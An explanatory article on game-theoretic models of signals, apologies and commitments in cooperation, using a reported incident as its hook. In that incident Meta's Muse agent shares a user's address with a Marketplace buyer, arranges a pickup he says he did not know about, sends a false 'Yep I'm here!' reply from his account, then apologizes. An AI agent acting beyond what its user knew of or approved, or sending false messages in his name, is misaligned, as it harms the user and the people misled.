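# Whether apologies and commitments from AI agents stabilize cooperation with humans

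## The cooperation problem and what signals can add to it

People often cooperate even when each could gain by cheating the other, partly because they communicate. They show what they intend to do, agree in advance on penalties for breaking promises, and apologize when something goes wrong. Biologists, economists and computer scientists use game theory to study these habits. The same questions now apply to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks for a person without waiting for a prompt at every step. Some of these agents make arrangements with strangers, fail to keep them, and apologize.

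In one such case, in late September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched that month, handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a computer keyboard. Muse bargained with a buyer, accepted a low offer, gave out Robb's address and agreed to a pickup. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes the evening from a screenshot of what Muse told Robb afterwards. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb didn't know about the visit. The buyer gave up at 9:38 and left a negative rating. Muse told Robb that the false reply "is on me" and that it had since used his account to apologize to the buyer and suggest a new date.

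It is less clear who was at fault than the headlines suggested. *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026) reports that Robb had entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies. A member of Meta's Muse team replied that in similar reports the agent had followed direct instructions and asked for permission, but Robb says it asked him only after the buyer had arrived. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) points out that the screenshots do not establish whether Muse exceeded its permissions. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Robb and the buyer eventually made amends.

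The apology was hard for the buyer to use because nothing in it could show whether the failure was an accident or whether a second appointment would go better. Muse also gave up nothing by writing it.

### The donation game

To find out when a message like that should change anyone's behaviour, researchers need a model of the temptation it has to overcome. The usual choice is the donation game. Two players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates pays a cost *c* and thereby gives the partner a larger benefit *b*. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, a player's own payoffs are these:

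| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Player defects** | 2 | 0 |

A player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the partner does: 2 rather than 1 against a cooperator, and 0 rather than −1 against a defector. The extra point is the cost *c* that the defector saves. So two players who each reason correctly about a single round both defect and get 0, when they could have had 1 each. This makes the game a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to cooperate doesn't change any of the payoffs in the table unless something else is attached to it.

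### Repetition, and what one mistake does to it

Cooperation becomes more likely when the same two players meet again. In the standard set-up, another round follows each round with probability ω, so a match lasts 1/(1 − ω) rounds on average. *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues, uses ω = 0.9, which gives an average of ten rounds.

Players can now base their choices on earlier rounds. The best-known rule for doing so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran. Two tit-for-tat players earn 10 points each over an average match. A player who always defects against a tit-for-tat partner earns 2 points in the first round and nothing after that. In general, a lone defector does worse than the tit-for-tat players around it when (*b*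 − *c*)/(1 − ω) > *b*, which simplifies to ω > *c*/*b*. Here that means ω above one half, or more than two rounds on average.

All of this assumes that players do what they mean to do. Models drop the assumption by adding noise, a probability α that a move comes out as its opposite. Han and colleagues set α at 0.05 in one of their main comparisons. That sounds small, but a ten-round match contains twenty moves, so the average match contains one slip. Suppose Ana and Ben both play tit-for-tat, and Ana defects by accident in round 2:

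| Round | Ana | Ben | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | defects (by accident) | cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | cooperates (copies Ben) | defects (copies Ana) | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | −1 | 2 |
| 6 | defects | cooperates | 2 | −1 |

Neither player wants this alternating retaliation, but it continues because each copies the other's last move. Over six rounds they earn 7 points between them, instead of the 12 they would have earned without the slip. Only another slip can break the pattern, and it may well make things worse. If the player whose turn it is to retaliate cooperates by mistake, both return to cooperation. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by mistake, both then copy a defection and get 0 every round until one of them slips again. In a long enough match,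 all four combinations of moves come up equally often, however rare the slips are, and each player averages half a point per round.

If Ana convinces Ben between rounds 2 and 3 that she had meant to cooperate, he carries on cooperating, and the pair finish the six rounds with 11 points. They lose one point to the accident instead of five, so an apology can save them up to four points.

Players can also repair mistakes without communicating. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates with a fixed probability after a partner's defection. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move if that move scored well and switches if it did not. After Ana's slip, two win-stay-lose-shift players would both defect in round 3, Ana because defecting had just earned her 2 points and Ben because cooperating had just lost him 1. Both would then get 0, switch, and cooperate again in round 4. However, both strategies are also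 lenient toward partners who defect deliberately. Against a partner who always defects, win-stay-lose-shift cooperates every second round and loses a point each time. A signal might help players distinguish a clumsy partner from a dishonest one, which they cannot do with a rule based only on moves.

### How evolutionary models reach their results

Most of the theory about promises and apologies models which behaviour would spread if people copied whoever was doing well, rather than what a clever player would choose. The method is fairly uniform across papers.

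Take a population of *N* players, each with a fixed strategy (*N* is 100 in the model of Han and colleagues). Everyone earns an average payoff from playing against the others. Then one player, A, looks at another, B, and adopts B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(*f*_B − *f*_A))),

where *f*_A and *f*_B are their payoffs and β is the strength of imitation. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. At β = 0.1, the value Han and colleagues use, a player copies somebody who earns one point more with probability 0.525. This is barely better than a coin toss, but the bias works at every comparison and it adds up. At large β players nearly always copy the better earner and hardly ever the worse.

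Imitation alone eventually leaves everybody using the same strategy, so modellers add mutation, in which a player occasionally switches to a random strategy without copying anyone. If mutation is very rare, the mathematics becomes much simpler. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015), following earlier work by Drew Fudenberg and Lorens Imhof, explains why. Each mutant strategy takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so the population is uniform nearly all the time. The modeller therefore needs only the chance that a single mutant takes over, called its fixation probability. For a mutant that does neither better nor worse than the residents, this is 1/*N*, or one in a hundred here. The fixation probabilities for every pair of strategies determine what share of its time the population spends in each. When a paper gives a strategy's "frequency"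 as 75 per cent, it usually means this share of time, not the share of players using the strategy at any one moment. The shortcut also holds for mutation rates that are not vanishingly small, according to *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025).

A quicker test compares two strategies at a time. Strategy A is risk-dominant against B if an A mutant is more likely to take over a population of B players than a B mutant is to take over a population of A players. In large populations this comes down to one inequality, where π_AB stands for what an A player earns against a B player:

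π_AA + π_AB > π_BA + π_BB.

In words, A does better than B against a partner who is equally likely to play either. In a single round of the donation game, with cooperation as A and defection as B, the left side is 1 − 1 = 0 and the right side is 2 + 0 = 2, so defection is risk-dominant. Over a ten-round match without noise, with tit-for-tat as A, the left side is 10 − 1 = 9 and the right side is still 2, so tit-for-tat is risk-dominant. According to the fixation formula, with these payoffs averaged per round, *N* = 100 and β = 0.1, tit-for-tat is about thirty times as likely to take over from defectors as defectors are to take over from it. A population with only these two strategies would spend about 97 per cent of its time in tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat needs more than three rounds on average to be risk-dominant, but only more than two to hold off a lone defector.

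That 97 per cent figure depends on which strategies are available. If a third strategy, always cooperating, is added, then without noise it earns exactly as much as tit-for-tat in a population of tit-for-tat players, so it can spread by chance. Defectors can then exploit the unconditional cooperators. Imhof, Fudenberg and Martin Nowak, in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, found that populations with these three strategies cycle from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. The pattern seems to be general. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the typical collapse as one in which a harmless mutant spreads by chance and allows a harmful one to invade, and cites simulations in which such indirect invasions made up more than 80 per cent of the transitions in populations above 500.

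If no strategy lasts for good, "stable" cooperation cannot mean permanent cooperation. A model can still show that a cooperative strategy resists invasion by defectors, meaning that it is risk-dominant against them or that the population spends most of its time playing it. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) make the same point about cycles in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, where the amount of cooperation observed depends on how long the cooperative periods last compared with the others.

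Experiments use a less demanding standard, in which cooperation counts as stable if it holds up over repeated rounds, played over an hour or so, instead of decaying. Earlier rounds matter a good deal. *Greater effects of mutual cooperation and defection on subsequent cooperation*, an experiment with human players, found that mutual cooperation and mutual defection affected later choices more in direct reciprocity, where people face the same partner again, than in generalized reciprocity, where people pass on to others the treatment they received. But twenty rounds of cooperation in a pair are weak evidence of how a defector would fare among such pairs if others could copy the defector's success.

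The models also have a weakness in how they treat mutation. They usually assume that a mutant is equally likely to adopt any available strategy. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, replaced this with other reasonable assumptions in two classic models, and cooperation fell in both. The mutation assumption also affects a result that motivates much of the work on commitments. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, Han and colleagues simulated a population that contained tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and unconditional cooperators, at noise levels up to 0.2, and defectors took over. Three of the seven strategies were defectors that differed only in how they treated a commitment. Nobody proposed one in this run, so the three behaved identically, and random mutation produced a defector three times in seven. Cooperative strategies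 that don't use commitments are probably weak under noise, but this set of strategies makes them look weaker than they are.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and their timing

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it doesn't lower the sender's payoff, it binds nobody and it cannot be checked. "I will cooperate", said before a single round of the donation game, is cheap talk. A defector gets 2 instead of 0 if the partner believes the message, so every defector has reason to send it, and a sensible listener learns nothing from it.

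Cheap talk can help when neither side gains by lying. Two friends who want to meet, for example, can settle on a café by text message. After the slip, Ana and Ben are in a similar position, since both would like to get back to cooperating. But a deliberate defector can send the same words. Against a partner who accepts every free apology, someone who defects and apologizes every round collects 2 points a round, or 20 over an average match, twice what an honest player earns.

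A costly signal avoids this problem by making it unprofitable to signal falsely. Suppose, in the ten-round game without noise, that players use tit-for-tat with anyone who first pays an entry cost *s*, and defect against everyone else. A newcomer who intends to cooperate earns 10 − *s*, while one who intends to defect earns 2 − *s*. Any cost between 2 and 10 therefore keeps defectors away and still leaves cooperators better off than staying out. Below 2, everyone pays and the signal carries no information; above 10, nobody pays. The signal works because cooperators gain more than defectors from being believed, not because of its cost alone. A longer relationship widens that gap.

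Signals of intention come before play, while the partner can still decide whether to cooperate or to play at all. Commitments also come before play, but they change the payoffs, because a player who breaks the agreement owes a penalty. A player who proposes a commitment also pays a cost to arrange it. An apology comes after a failure, when the partner has already lost something and has to decide whether to carry on, retaliate or leave. Several economic and ecological models treat the apology as a costly signal, and Han and colleagues report that these models share the conclusion that an apology must be costly enough to count as sincere.

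Before the meeting, Muse agreed to a pickup, a promise it faced no penalty for breaking. Afterwards it apologized, but only in words. It gave up nothing to send either message. The only sanction, a bad rating from the buyer, went to Robb, who said he did not know about the deal.

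## Showing and reading intentions before play

Cheap talk before a single round gives a sensible listener no information. It is slightly more useful in evolutionary models, where cooperators can benefit from a new signal until defectors start using it. Players can also ignore what a partner says and infer the partner's intentions from earlier moves, which are harder to fake.

### The secret handshake

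Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, worked out what happens when mutants recognize each other by a costless signal, the "secret handshake" of the paper's subtitle. In a single round of the donation game, the argument needs three strategies. Silent defectors send nothing and defect. Handshakers send the signal, cooperate with anyone else who sends it, and defect against everybody who doesn't. Mimics send the signal and always defect. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the player in each row earns:

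| | Against a silent defector | Against a handshaker | Against a mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Silent defector** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Handshaker** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Mimic** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In a population of silent defectors, everyone earns 0. The first handshaker also earns 0, since it has nobody to cooperate with. If another player happens to copy it, the two handshakers earn a point whenever they meet, and the defectors get none of this. With 100 players and β = 0.1, as before, a single handshaker takes over the population with a probability of about 2.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent by chance alone.

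Now everyone earns 1, until a mimic appears. It collects 2 from every handshaker it meets and has a nearly 10 per cent chance of taking over. If it does, everyone sends the signal, defects and earns 0 again. Robson concluded that in the single-round prisoner's dilemma, a population can reach the better outcome temporarily but not permanently.

The result is different in games where nobody gains by lying. In a stag hunt, each hunter gets the most by hunting a stag with the other. A hunter who signals "stag" and then goes after a hare only hurts itself, so mimics don't spread. Skyrms (2002), in *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information*, found that signals can change how populations playing such games evolve, even when sending them doesn't lower the sender's payoff.

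Robson thought the handshake made the evolution of cooperation "ultimately inevitable" in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A mimic does badly among handshakers who play tit-for-tat with each other over ten rounds, but repetition keeps it out, as it does with ordinary tit-for-tat. The handshake only helps cooperation get started, because a handshaker, unlike a lone tit-for-tat player, doesn't lose a point to every defector it meets. No strategy in the repeated game lasts for good, so "inevitable" can only mean that cooperation will appear, not that it will stay.

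### Why cooperation comes in episodes

After the mimics have won, silent defectors do exactly as well as they do, so the signal can fall out of use by chance, and a new handshaker can then start again. This happens faster if sending the signal lowers the sender's payoff, as it can in Wiseman and Yilankaya's *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*. If the sender loses 0.1 points, for example, mimics among mimics earn −0.1 and a silent defector earns 0, so defectors have a reason to stop signalling. The loss doesn't protect handshakers from mimics, because both bear it. It also makes it harder for handshakers to get started, because they do better than silent defectors only once there are about eleven of them among the hundred. Still, Wiseman and Yilankaya proved that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time even as mutation becomes vanishingly rare.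 *Coevolution of Cooperation, Preferences, and Cooperative Signals in Social Dilemmas* (2019) contains a related proof that a prisoner's dilemma with signals can have a cooperative equilibrium made up of repeating cycles.

Cooperators can also switch to a signal that the mimics don't send. Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, compare this to fashion, where early adopters drop a style once everybody wears it. This suggests that cooperators gain from having more signals to choose from. In the model of Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011), *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, cooperative strategies do better as the number of signals grows. The signals have no meaning in advance, and players come to discriminate between them as the population evolves.

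A simplified calculation helps to explain why. Count silence as one of the signals, and allow one type of handshaker and one type of defector for each signal. The fixation formula then gives the share of time that the population spends cooperating:

| Number of signals | Defectors pick a signal at random | Defectors copy the signal in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 11% |
| 5 | 50% | 17% |
| 10 | 69% | 19% |

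In the middle column, a defector who appears among cooperators with ten signals has one chance in ten of sending the right one. Handshakers who appear among defectors have nine unused signals. So cooperative episodes start more easily and last longer. In the right-hand column, everything else is the same, but new defectors can see which signal works and send it. The advantage of a large repertoire then mostly disappears, and the share never gets much above 20 per cent however many signals there are.

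In models of this kind, players who imitate others normally copy both their signal and their behaviour, so a defector cannot deliberately adopt the cooperators' signal while still defecting. People can easily do that, so the benefit Santos and colleagues found is probably smaller wherever defectors can observe cooperators.

### Inferring intentions from past moves

*Intention Recognition Promotes The Emergence of Cooperation* (Han, Pereira and Santos, 2011) models a player that ignores signals. This "intention recognizer" remembers both players' moves from its last *M* rounds with a given partner. "Intention" here means the partner's general disposition to cooperate with the recognizer or exploit it.

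The inference starts from the recognizer's own record. If it has cooperated in every remembered round, it assumes that the partner trusts it fully; if it has always defected, it assumes no trust. It then supposes that a partner who trusts it intends to cooperate with probability *h*, which is at least one half and measures the recognizer's optimism. For a partner who doesn't trust it, the probability is 1 − *h*. Finally it updates this estimate by Bayes' rule on the partner's record, and cooperates if good intentions are at least as likely as bad ones. All of this reduces to one condition. The recognizer cooperates when

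(2*h* − 1)*P* + *Q* ≥ 0,

where *P* is the number of times it has cooperated minus the number of times it has defected, and *Q* is the same difference for the partner.

Suppose Ana and Ben play again, this time as recognizers with a two-round memory and *h* = 0.6. Both cooperate in round 1, and Ana defects by accident in round 2. Ben has cooperated twice, so he assumes that Ana trusts him and puts the chance that she means well at 60 per cent. Her one cooperation and one defection fit either intention equally well, so his estimate stays at 60 per cent and he cooperates. Ana has seen Ben cooperate twice, so she cooperates too. They finish six rounds with 11 points between them, the same total as if Ana had apologized convincingly, without either sending a message.

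The same evidence leads to the opposite decision in a bad relationship. Suppose a recognizer and an unconditional defector have been defecting against each other, and the defector cooperates once by accident. The defector's record is again one cooperation and one defection, but the recognizer has defected twice, so it estimates a 40 per cent chance that the defector has good intentions, and it defects again. Tit-for-tat would cooperate in the next round and lose a point.

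To compare strategies, Han and colleagues put each one into a population with unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. The average match lasted ten rounds. The table gives the share of time that the population spent in the strategy under two sets of conditions:

| | *b*/*c* = 2, β = 0.1, noise 0.01 | *b*/*c* = 3, β = 1, noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Intention recognizer (*M* = 2)** | 68% | 91% |
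| **Tit-for-tat** | 54% | 10% |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift** | 4% | 0% |

Tit-for-tat competes closely with the recognizers when mistakes are rare and selection is weak, but not when mistakes are common and players nearly always copy the better earner. Win-stay-lose-shift does badly in both cases because defectors exploit it. It does much better when tit-for-tat is also present and limits the number of defectors, but the recognizers still do best in a population with all five strategies.

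A longer memory improved the recognizer's judgement, so it defected less often against other recognizers and cooperated less often with defectors. More optimism made it more tolerant of slips by a partner with a good record, but slower to correct its first impression if the slips came early. Han and colleagues therefore suggest that optimism should start low and grow with the relationship.

In a second paper, *The Role of Intention Recognition in The Evolution of Cooperative Behavior*, Han, Pereira and Santos (2011) trained a recognizer on recorded matches to identify which of four known strategies a partner was using. With 5 per cent noise, it identified 99.9 per cent of unconditional defectors, 86 per cent of unconditional cooperators and 82 per cent of tit-for-tat players, but only 58 per cent of win-stay-lose-shift players. It then made the move that had earned the highest payoff against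 the identified strategy in the training matches.

This recognizer is more exploitative than the first. It classifies a partner who has cooperated twice as an unconditional cooperator and defects in round 3. It keeps defecting unless the partner retaliates, in which case it reclassifies the partner and soon returns to cooperation. When two of these recognizers meet, they lose one round to mutual defection before settling into cooperation. Exploiting unconditional cooperators keeps those cooperators from spreading by chance, which would let defectors invade. In simulations with unconditional cooperators and defectors, this recognizer always took over once *b*/*c* reached about 1.4, while tit-for-tat needed 2.1. The recognizers also won in a larger mixture that included generous tit-for-tat and started with twice as many defectors as players of any other strategy. When Han and colleagues removed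 the recognizers, the defectors won.

Neither model deducts anything from an agent's payoff for recognizing intentions, although doing so takes more memory and computation than tit-for-tat. Han, Moniz Pereira and colleagues (2015) report that intention recognition supports cooperation better when combined with commitments and apologies.

### What keeps mimics out

The argument against the handshake applies to any signal. If listeners treat everyone who sends it alike, honest senders and mimics receive the same benefits, but mimics don't give up points to cooperate. In a single round with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, if listeners believe the signal, an honest sender earns 1 point and a mimic earns 2, minus whatever each loses by sending it. The mimic does worse only if it loses over a point more by signaling than the honest sender does, which is impossible if the mimic loses nothing by signaling.

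The condition requires only that a signal be harder for dishonest senders than for honest ones, so honest senders needn't give up anything. Biologists have argued for decades about whether honest signals must burden the sender. The handicap principle holds that they must, like the peacock's tail, which only a strong bird can support. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022) argues instead that signals stay honest because senders in different conditions face different trade-offs. Somebody who is already on the train to a meeting can easily send a photo from the window, while somebody who stayed at home has to fake one. The photo is a reliable signal as long as faking one is harder than taking one.

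A model of bacteria supports this view. Some bacteria release molecules that let them sense how many others are nearby, and cooperate only when there are enough. In *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* (2024), cooperators gave off a basic signal as a by-product of cooperating, while liars, which did not cooperate, had to spend resources to produce it. Mutation could create liars at any time, but they survived only where signalling and responding took very few resources, and even there they were extremely rare. The sender of a written promise lacks the cooperators' advantage, because a written promise is not a by-product of cooperating.

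Lindenfors (2013), in *The green beards of language*, describes signals that nobody can fake. Speaking a language proves that the speaker knows it, because the ability and the evidence for it are the same thing. Lindenfors applies this only to the fact that people speak and to which language they use. What they say, including any promise, can still be a lie.

Free signals can also support cooperation when players meet some partners more often than others. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) models players on a network who announce a cooperative intention or stay silent, at no cost, before they choose their moves. A mimic announces cooperation and then defects. If its neighbours copy it, it soon meets only other mimics and earns nothing. The signals support cooperation only in a limited range of conditions. Outside that range, cooperation either survives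 through the network structure alone or collapses.

Past moves satisfy the cost condition better than words do. A defector can build a cooperator's record only by cooperating, which costs it *c* and gives its partner *b* each time. A perfect imitation of a cooperator is therefore as good for the partner as a real one, but an imperfect imitation may be enough to keep the partner cooperating. For example, a player could alternate between cooperating and defecting, starting with cooperation, against the first type of recognizer with a two-round memory. The recognizer remembers at most one defection, balanced by one cooperation, and it has cooperated itself, so it forgives every time. Over ten rounds without noise, the alternator earns 15 points and the recognizer 0, whereas two recognizers earn 10 each. Against tit-for-tat, the alternator would earn only 7. A longer memory doesn't solve the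 problem, because at *h* = 0.6 a recognizer that has cooperated for ten rounds still cooperates after six defections. The alternator exploits the same tolerance that lets the recognizer repair accidents, and no such player took part in the comparisons that the recognizer won.

Recognition also depends on past moves, so both types of recognizer cooperate with everyone in the first round. A defector who leaves after one round, or who can return under a new name, gets 2 points from a recognizer every time.

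## How commitments with penalties hold off defectors

The penalty in a commitment can deter a defector even when it meets each partner only once and they have no record of its past behaviour. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models this by adding a stage before a single round of the donation game. One player can propose that both cooperate, and pays the arrangement cost ε to make the agreement reliable. A partner who accepts and then defects owes the proposer the penalty δ. If the partner refuses, the two don't play and both get 0.

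### The proposer and its rivals

A proposer offers this agreement to everyone and keeps it. A refuser turns down every proposal and defects against anybody who plays without an agreement. A false accepter agrees and then defects. A free-rider never proposes; it agrees and cooperates if its partner proposes, and defects otherwise. The population also contains unconditional cooperators, who never propose but accept every proposal and always cooperate.

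With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and ε = 0.25, a proposer and its partner earn:

| Partner | Proposer earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Another proposer** | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 0.75 | 1 |
| **Free-rider** | 0.75 | 1 |
| **Refuser** | 0 | 0 |
| **False accepter** | δ − 1.25 | 2 − δ |

When two proposers meet, they need only one agreement, so each loses half of ε on average. Refusers, false accepters and free-riders all defect against one another and get a payoff of 0.

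These payoffs are enough to work out when proposers are risk-dominant. Against false accepters, they need

The inequality (*b* − *c* − ε/2) + (δ − *c* − ε) > (*b* − δ) + 0 simplifies to δ > *c* + 3ε/4.

Against free-riders, they need

(*b* − *c* − ε/2) + (*b* − *c* − ε) > (*b* − *c*) + 0, which simplifies to ε < 2(*b* − *c*)/3.

Both results agree with the conditions Han and colleagues give. In the example, the penalty must exceed 1.19 and the arrangement cost, ε, must stay below 0.67. Proposers can beat refusers more easily, because they only need ε to be below 2(*b* − *c*), or 2 points.

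A false accepter saves *c* by breaking the agreement, so a penalty of *c* cancels that gain. The extra 3ε/4 makes up for what the proposer spends on arranging agreements. The limit on ε matters because free-riders benefit from agreements without ever arranging one. If ε is small, proposers still earn more than free-riders, because two proposers cooperate when they meet, while two free-riders defect. If ε is large, everyone does better by waiting for someone else to propose, and once everyone waits, nobody cooperates.

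The fixation formula gives the share of time that a population of 100 spends in each strategy at β = 0.1, when both conditions hold and when one of them fails:

| | Both hold (ε = 0.25, δ = 4) | Arranging costs too much (ε = 1, δ = 4) | Penalty too low (ε = 0.25, δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | 68% | 16% | 12% |
| **Free-rider** | 11% | 52% | 11% |
| **False accepter** | 3% | 5% | 58% |
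| **Refuser** | 14% | 24% | 18% |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 5% | 3% | 1% |

Halving the penalty in the first column, from 4 to 2, lowers the proposers' share only from 68 to 64 per cent. Han and colleagues likewise found that once the penalty is past the threshold, raising it further makes little difference. Above the threshold, how well proposers do depends on the arrangement cost.

Even in the first column, the population goes through the same kind of cycle as with tit-for-tat, except that unconditional cooperators don't replace proposers by chance alone, because they have the advantage of avoiding the arrangement cost. In a related model, Han (2021), *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, found that occasional mistakes can slow this replacement. When a player mistakenly fails to accept an agreement, unconditional cooperators cooperate anyway and get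 exploited. Players who cooperate only under an agreement avoid this, which gives them an advantage they lack when nobody makes mistakes.

### Paying for the agreement

A proposer can also refuse to play unless the partner pays half of the arrangement cost ε, so a free-rider must contribute or miss the game. The conditions then loosen to δ > *c* + ε/4 and ε < 2(*b* − *c*), which in the example means a penalty above 1.06 and an arrangement cost below 2. These proposers would still be risk-dominant at ε = 1, where free-riders take over in the table.

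Han and colleagues compared commitments with costly punishment, in which a player pays to fine a defector without any earlier agreement. With an arrangement cost of about 0.05, commitments produced as much cooperation as punishment did with a fine of about 14. Only players who accepted a commitment can be fined under it, so defectors cannot use it against cooperators, as they can with ordinary punishment. Punishment did better when the arrangement cost was high, because it also fined the free-riders.

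The conditions for risk-dominance don't mean that proposers can keep free-riders out altogether. A lone free-rider among proposers earns 1 point while they earn 0.875, so others will copy it. The usual rare-mutation shortcut hides what happens then. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, used a method that allows lasting mixtures, and found that proposers and free-riders often settle down together. The two earn the same when the proposers' share of the population is

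(*b* − *c* − ε) / (*b* − *c* − ε/2),

or 86 per cent in the example. Cooperation then fails only when two free-riders meet, in about 2 per cent of encounters.

All of this assumes that proposers pay only once they know the partner will accept. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also modelled proposers who pay in advance and lose ε whenever the partner refuses. Proposers then made up 75 per cent of the mixture, but without free-riders in the model, refusers took over. The payoffs explain why free-riders help proposers. In a population of refusers, a lone proposer pays 0.25 in every encounter and gets nothing back. But while nobody proposes, free-riders earn as much as refusers, so they can become common by chance. Once they make up more than a quarter of the population, a proposer finds enough willing partners to cover its costs.

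### Groups, and what to do about refusers

In a public goods game, each of *N* players decides whether to contribute *c* points to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by *r* and shared equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. With *N* = 5, *r* = 3 and *c* = 1, each player makes a net gain of 2 points if everyone contributes, but gets back only 0.6 points from their own contribution.

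Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2014), in *Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?*, extended the commitment model to this game. Proposers split the arrangement cost and divide any penalties between them. Writing *F*_N for the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*, they are risk-dominant against free-riders and false accepters when

ε ≤ *c*(*r* − 1)/*F*_N and δ ≥ [(*N* − *r*)*c* + *F*_N ε] / (*N F*_(N−1)).

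For this group of five, the arrangement cost ε can be up to 0.88. With ε = 0.25, a penalty of 0.25 is enough to make proposers risk-dominant, because a single proposer among four false accepters collects the penalty from each of them. That penalty is too small to discourage a lone cheat. A false accepter among four proposers gets 2.4 points minus the penalty, while each member of an honest group gets 1.95, so the cheat does better until the penalty reaches 0.45.

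Han and colleagues state that proposers can bear a higher arrangement cost in larger groups. With *r* held fixed, however, their inequality implies that the limit on this cost falls as groups grow, reaching 0.68 for ten players.

Refusers are also harder to deal with in groups. A proposer who won't play with a refuser loses one partner in a pair, but in a group cancels the project for everyone. If one player in ten is a refuser, about 59 per cent of randomly formed groups of five have no refusers, compared with only 12 per cent of groups of twenty.

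Proposers can instead pay an extra cost to limit a refuser's access to the pot. Suppose four proposers face one refuser, with ε = 0.25, and limiting access costs the proposers 1 point in total:

| Policy | Each proposer earns | Refuser earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancel the project** | 0 | 0 |
| **Give the refuser half a share** | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| **Exclude the refuser completely** | 1.69 | 0 |

In this group, limiting players who refuse to half a share is just enough to make refusing slightly worse than proposing. Han and colleagues found that restricting access generally works better than cancelling if the restriction is strong enough and its cost is low enough, and that its advantage grows with group size. In the example, complete exclusion is better than cancelling up to a cost of a little over 3 points. If proposers can't restrict access at all, they do better to cancel. This may often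 be the case, since a public good is by definition difficult to keep people away from.

Experiments with human groups are consistent with part of this. Han and colleagues cite one in which contributions were high under a binding agreement and low when nothing enforced it, and another in which people paid a deposit that they got back only if they contributed. Large deposits got people to contribute, and the most successful groups refused to start the project unless everyone joined. Nobody had to pay to arrange the agreement in either experiment, so neither tested the condition on ε.

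### Agreements about who does what

Commitments are useful for a different reason when players need to coordinate. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) models two firms that each choose between a more profitable and a less profitable technology, and compete if they choose the same one. In one example, if the firms choose differently, one earns 5 and the other 1. If competition halves the revenue from a shared technology, both earn 2 when they choose the profitable one. The firms would therefore earn a total of 6 rather than 4 by choosing differently, but each wants the other to take the worse technology.

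An agreement can solve this if it includes a side payment. With an arrangement cost of 0.1, the firm that earns 5 pays for the arrangement and gives the other 1.95, which leaves each with 2.95. A firm that agrees to take the worse technology and then takes the better one gets 2 instead of 2.95, so it loses by cheating even without a penalty. With these numbers, the minimum penalty that Ogbo and colleagues derive is below zero.

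The side payment needs enforcing because the firm with the better technology owes the 1.95 after both firms have invested, and it could keep the money. None of the eight strategies in the model involves withholding the payment.

Agreements help less when firms gain less from choosing different technologies. In the same example, an agreement that costs 0.1 to arrange is worthwhile only if a technology keeps less than about 66 per cent of its revenue when firms share it. Above that level, agreements bring little benefit and can lower average earnings. In groups of five, commitments helped when the market had room for only some firms to use the better technology. When all five could use it without competing, firms that never proposed an agreement did best.

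### Proposing only when in doubt

People rarely draw up a contract with a close friend, partly because they can predict what the friend will do and partly because asking might seem distrustful. *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* (Han, Santos and colleagues, 2015) models a player that works similarly. It predicts whether its partner intends to cooperate and rates its confidence from 0 to 1. If its confidence exceeds a threshold, it cooperates with a partner it expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. Otherwise it proposes a commitment.

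A recognizer that proposes a commitment only when it can't predict its partner avoids the arrangement cost in its other encounters and leaves free-riders fewer agreements to benefit from. A free-rider who receives no proposal intends to defect, so a recognizer who sees this defects too. If the recognizer needs a commitment in half of its encounters and predicts perfectly in the others, the highest arrangement cost at which it is risk-dominant against free-riders doubles, from 0.67 to 1.33 in the running example. More generally, the limit is 2(*b* − *c*)/(3*q*), where *q* is the share of encounters in which it proposes a commitment.

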